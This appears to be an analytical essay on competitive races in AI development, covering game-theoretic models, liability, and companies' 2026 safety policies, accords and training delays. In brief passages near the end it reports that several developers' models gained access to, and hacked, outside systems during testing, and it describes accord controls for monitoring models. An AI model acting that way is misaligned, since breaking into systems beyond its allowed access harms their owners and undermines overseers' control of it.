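| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 7 |

Two players who always chose safe development would get 59 points each, but people chose unsafe development more than half the time even when the maximum risk was 90%. A player who chose unsafe development just once against someone who always played safe would win the whole prize at little risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they found almost no difference. The effect size, which is the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread between people, was 0.03. They later added a 10% version, which differed from the other two by small to moderate effect sizes of 0.34 and 0.32. People's willingness to gamble in a separate task didn't predict their choices in the race.

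The opponent's last move was the best predictor of a player's next move. In the most detailed analysis, an unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8, enough to raise a 50% chance to 65%. This estimate is for a player who had just played safe and was in an average position in the race.

Falling behind had a weaker effect. If both players had just chosen safe development, being one step further behind multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice by about 1.3, which would raise a 50% chance to 57%. This result was barely statistically significant, and it lost significance when the analysis left out first-round choices. The effect also seemed to disappear after a player's own unsafe choice, when players who were ahead were slightly more likely to take another risk. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people copy a rival's unsafe choices than that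 they take more risks when they fall behind.

Both findings came from analyses the researchers had not planned, and they describe associations rather than proven causes. A setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, so the experiment can't show how people behave when one competitor's mistake could destroy everyone.

### Rewards for safety

Models of AI races often leave out the ordinary reasons companies have to make safe products. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes several. Customers avoid products they know to be dangerous or pay less for them. Accidents damage a company's reputation, expose it to lawsuits and may bring burdensome regulation. A company's staff and investors may also care about the harm it does.

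Liability can greatly reduce the chance of disaster in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Suppose a team whose AI causes a disaster faces a penalty half as large as the value of success. If the leader is ahead by 0.2 and e is 0.5, the penalty makes the second team less willing to take risks, so the leader can raise its safety from 0.4 to 0.8. The chance of disaster then falls from 60% to 20%.

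A court can hold a company liable only if both survive the disaster, so liability is a better deterrent against accidents that harm some people than against human extinction. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote, think the usual rewards for safety are weaker in AI than in most industries. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, and some of the harm falls on people who never bought it. A company that pays for only part of the harm it causes will spend too little on prevention.

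They also question whether arriving first is worth so much. A company that enters a market later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and may know more about what customers and regulators want. If being first brings only a small advantage, companies have less reason to cut corners. Developers also cooperate more easily if they trust one another, if each loses little when a rival breaks its word, and if all of them suffer when everyone does.

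In the unpublished paper *AI races*, Ord goes further and argues that companies are unlikely to compete down to very low levels of safety, because all of them would do better with another arrangement, such as drawing lots to decide who drops out. This gives companies a good reason to look for a deal, but they also need a way to stop the losers from continuing in secret.

### How beliefs about the date and the danger matter

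The arrival date matters most directly in the model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). Developers earn a small benefit each round and a large prize when one of them finishes, and over time they copy whichever strategies do best. In one example, the prize is 10,000 and the benefit is 4 a round. If the race takes 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 a round, so speed matters most. If it takes a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 a round, and developers care more about protecting their steady income. When unsafe development carries a 60% risk of a setback, unsafe strategies prevail in the short race and safe ones in the long race.

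Suppose unsafe development is v times as fast as safe development, and the prize is near enough to outweigh everything else. Two unsafe developers finish v times as fast as two safe ones, but each has a probability p of losing its winnings to a setback. Both are better off being safe if v(1 − p) is less than 1, or p > 1 − 1/v. But safe strategies spread by imitation only if the risk is higher, at p > 1 − 1/(3v), because an unsafe developer who meets a safe one takes the whole prize. If v is 1.5, these limits are 33% and 78%. Between 33% and 78%, developers race even though they would all gain by being careful. Han and colleagues find that below 33%, rules against unsafe development could do more harm than good, though they count only the developers' payoffs.

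The other models use dates and dangers differently:

| Model | Belief that AI is near | Belief that AI is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | No direct effect, though it could change how large a lead seems | Makes the second team less willing to cut corners, so the leader can be safer |
| Gan | The start date has no effect, but labs race harder if they expect a short takeoff | Makes each month of delay more valuable |
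| Fudenberg and Koh | No finish date, but firms race if safety is too far behind when they start | Can turn pacing into the best choice |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | The date is a result of the race: more resources per firm bring it forward | Can make winning a loss on average, though firms may still race |

In Gan's model, with the strength of competition held fixed, labs spend 33% of their computing power on capability research if a full-speed takeoff would last 36 months, but 95%, the maximum, if it would last 9. The labs' view of the danger matters at least as much. If they thought the risk at racing speed was 25% instead of 75%, each month of delay would seem to remove only about a fifth as much danger. With the prize unchanged, they would have no reason to spend less than the maximum.

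Governments face similar incentives. RAND modelled the international race to AGI as a trade-off between the advantage of arriving first and dangers such as losing control of AI, and its results suggest that incentives will continue to favour acceleration. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that the belief that the first country to develop AGI could dominate the world may set off a race between the United States and China. In the first model, that belief raises e because it makes a rival's success seem almost as bad as a disaster.

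A careful developer also has to consider what its rivals believe about the risk. Take the leader with a lead of 0.2 and e at 0.5, whose safety was 0.4. Suppose it knows that taking no precautions would make disaster certain, but the second team puts the chance at only 80%. The second team is then willing to abandon every precaution to win. The leader can stay ahead only by lowering its safety to 0.2, which raises the true chance of disaster from 60% to 80%, even though the leader's forecast was correct.

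## What competing developers have done

Models of AI races predict that developers will cut back on safety when a rival is close, and that they may want a rule that binds everyone but keep racing if there isn't one. The companies' written policies and their choices in 2026 are some evidence on both predictions.

To tell whether competition explains what a company did, it helps to ask what it had promised, what it did when a rival moved, what it gave up, and whether another motive would have led to the same choice. What it gave up matters because a gesture that requires little sacrifice is weak evidence of a company's intentions. If you think there is a 50% chance that a company would accept slower progress for the sake of safety, hearing it call for a slowdown might not change your estimate much. A willing company might make that call 90% of the time and an unwilling one 60% of the time,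 since the call is easy to make and looks responsible, so hearing it should raise your estimate only to 60%. But if a willing company would give up a year's lead 30% of the time and an unwilling one 2% of the time, seeing a company do so should raise your estimate from 50% to 94%.

### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and requires safeguards once a model reaches them. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has released an equally capable model without comparable safeguards, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

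Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI published it in April 2025, but there is a reasonable argument for it. If attackers can already get the same help from a rival's unguarded model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent little additional harm. However, each company would judge the risk it adds against a baseline that already includes the risk added by others. If five companies in turn each raised the risk by 4%, an increase none of them considered meaningful, the total risk would rise by 22%. The promise to stay more protective than the rival is also weak if the rival is careless. A company that blocks 99% of dangerous requests could drop to 60% and still be more protective than a rival that blocks half. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

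Anthropic changed its promises more sharply. Its earlier policy committed it "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards", whatever other companies did. Anthropic had also warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. It rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from the measures it thinks the whole industry should adopt. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

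Anthropic says it weakened its promise because if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time, in remarks quoted by PC Gamer, that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But the policy states that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen", so Anthropic was acting on what it expected rivals to do, not responding to a particular release.

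The new policy still contains three promises that depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction in risk, and to delay if necessary |
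| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at up to five times their cost. The threshold is also met if automated research appears to have doubled the pace of AI progress and further acceleration seems likely. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, so the company may be close to meeting the second condition.

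None of the three promises applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. The first promise resembles the leader's best choice in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where a bigger lead allows more safety. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations but does not promise to.

The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, reviewed the change in a piece titled *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It thought honesty about constraints was better than commitments a company wouldn't keep, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The rewrite shows that Anthropic expected to lose something by keeping its old promise, but not how much of that loss would be influence over safety and how much would be revenue, since a company that cared only about revenue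 would also have wanted to drop the promise.

### Calls for a common slowdown

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signers that day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later reached 1,171. The signers wrote that each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They wanted the ability to slow down but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

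The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Their statement is a firsthand account of the competition from people who help set its pace. However, signing was easy for them, and blaming the race is convenient for executives who would rather not slow down. Employees who feel no competitive pressure also had less reason to sign.

On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that leaders of some of the largest rival companies had joined him. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) later named them as Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI.

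Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Outside evaluators need not slow a company down much, but a limit on pace could make it fall behind unless rivals accepted the same limit. This choice fits the prediction that companies will race while asking for a common rule. It also fits a less flattering explanation, that a company risks little by asking for a rule if it doubts the government will impose one.

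### The White House accord

The companies did reach an agreement that month, but it set no pace. On 29 September President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed that companies training and deploying the most advanced models should have four layers of control:

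1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and stop it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure the company acts on them.

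The accord is voluntary and has no penalties or speed limits. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. Better controls could prevent some accidents, but in Gan's model, audits without a speed limit leave labs with the same reason to race.

The companies also had reason to sign because self-regulation might head off stricter laws. Several had recently disclosed that their models had gained access to outside systems during testing. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Amodei called the accord only "a start". By contrast, David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

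That day, OpenAI also launched products meant to make AI more capable and independent, and Altman said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". At the same time, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. The delay may have eased some pressure from investors, but it did not slow the company's products or fundraising.

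### Anthropic's six-week delay

Two months after the accord, Anthropic went further than an audit and announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) said the company had moved pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January to improve the model's alignment and its security against theft. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

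Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (Prokerala) reports that the company postponed the general release of some advanced models but continued smaller research projects. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes this as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

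The AI Futures Project estimated how much time these measures would buy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives these median estimates:

| Measure | Delay to a Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei wants the law to require | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

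In the model, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, because research continues while the training run is on hold. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Earlier in November, the group had forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and a few days would hardly change that date.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". He and Lifland can both be right, because releasing the next model six weeks later could cost Anthropic sales while barely slowing the research that leads to more dangerous systems. The safety work could also be worth more than the delay, since better security is useful even if dangerous capabilities arrive on nearly the same date.

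Outsiders can't easily tell how much the pause slowed Anthropic's progress. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, an employee would probably expose it. The reassignment of 100 employees is harder to explain as part of a normal schedule, but nobody outside the company knows how much progress their old teams lost.

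Money may also have influenced Anthropic's decision. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company's shares began trading on 19 November, after a record public offering that raised $81 billion. Anthropic announced the delay 11 days later. A company with that much new money can wait more easily than one that still has to impress investors. This doesn't make the delay insincere, but a poorer company under the same competitive pressure might have chosen differently.

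Axios reported that Sacks dismissed Amodei's November proposals for legislation as "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes regulation for its own benefit. Mandatory testing can protect a rich company from smaller competitors that can't afford it. But a waiting period would bind Anthropic too, and Anthropic recommends in its safety policy that smaller developers be spared unnecessary compliance work. Still, a limit on everyone's pace could help the leading companies stay ahead. Anthropic has reasons of both self-interest and safety to support such a rule, so its support does little to show which motive is stronger.

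### When competition rewards safety

Amodei argues that competition can also make companies safer, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. This would give companies a commercial reason to improve safety, because they compete for staff as well as customers. But the evidence is Amodei's own account, and it concerns practices that rivals could adopt without falling far behind.

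*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects that by staying at the front, Anthropic encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. Mowshowitz also points out that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei accepts this, but says the effect is stronger for the leader.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post offered rough numbers in Anthropic's defence. Suppose AI development goes well 80% of the time if Anthropic leads it and 60% of the time if anyone else does. If Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of arriving first, staying in the race gives a 67% chance of a good outcome and dropping out gives 60%. But if Anthropic's presence makes everyone hurry and that lowers both success rates by 10 percentage points, staying gives only 57%. The case for racing depends on how much Anthropic speeds up its rivals, which nobody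 has measured.

The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) that the Chinese developer had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, which doubled its failure rate. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the possible improvement.

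Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) reports that, despite this choice, by 3 December the model led the open-weight models, which anyone can download, on an index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's decision is therefore evidence against the idea that competition always forces developers to keep every dangerous ability. But a test score doesn't show how many customers the company lost, and Moonshot may also have wanted to avoid blame for attacks it couldn't stop once people had downloaded the model. The new model is also far better at hacking than the old one, even with the material removed.

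### Rivalry with China

Amodei gives rivalry with China as a reason not to stop, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week training delay or a 14-day wait would use up little of that lead. A 60- to 90-day wait could use up most of it by the time AI exceeded top human experts, if China did not slow down too. A unilateral slowdown of several years would use up all of it.

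Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, so he thinks an international agreement is probably essential. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the race. Amodei rejects a pause but also wants coordination with China. Both take the rivalry seriously, but they disagree about how much time safety requires and whether a pause would make an agreement more likely.

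The US government has sent conflicting signals about working with China on AI safety. In his essay, Amodei welcomes its steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But three days after the accord, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had rejected calls to cooperate on safety, despite progress at a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping. Moonshot's choice shows that at least one Chinese developer will give up some capability to limit misuse, but it is little evidence of whether the Chinese government would keep an agreement to slow down.

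Rivalry with China better explains why American AI companies refuse to stop altogether than why they move as fast as they do. Amodei says these companies' closest competitors are usually one another. If staying ahead of China were their only concern, they could all slow down by a few weeks and keep most of their lead. That they haven't agreed on even a short delay suggests that competition for customers, staff and investment also matters, or that they don't trust one another to keep a deal.

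### Separating competition from other motives

Two leading developers have put in writing that the safety measures they require of themselves may depend on what competitors do, and one of them gave up a stronger promise for that reason. This is the clearest evidence that competition affects developers' conduct. In none of these cases is a company known to have loosened a particular safeguard because a particular rival had released a model without one. The cases also can't show how much of Anthropic's or OpenAI's conduct competition explains, because nobody can observe how either company would behave without rivals.

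The public record probably makes companies look more careful than they are, because they can announce when they delay a model for safety but have every reason not to disclose skipped tests. On the day of the accord, for example, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Competition could explain that decision, but so could poor judgment or honest disagreement about the danger.

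Future choices could be more informative. Anthropic has said it will extend its training delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January 2027. If a rival releases a stronger model first and Anthropic still extends the delay, that would be fairly strong evidence that it will give up some of its competitive position for safety. If it starts training on time, outsiders will need to know whether it met its own standard or lowered it. OpenAI's clause could provide a more direct test, because the company has promised to say publicly if it weakens its safeguards in response to a rival.
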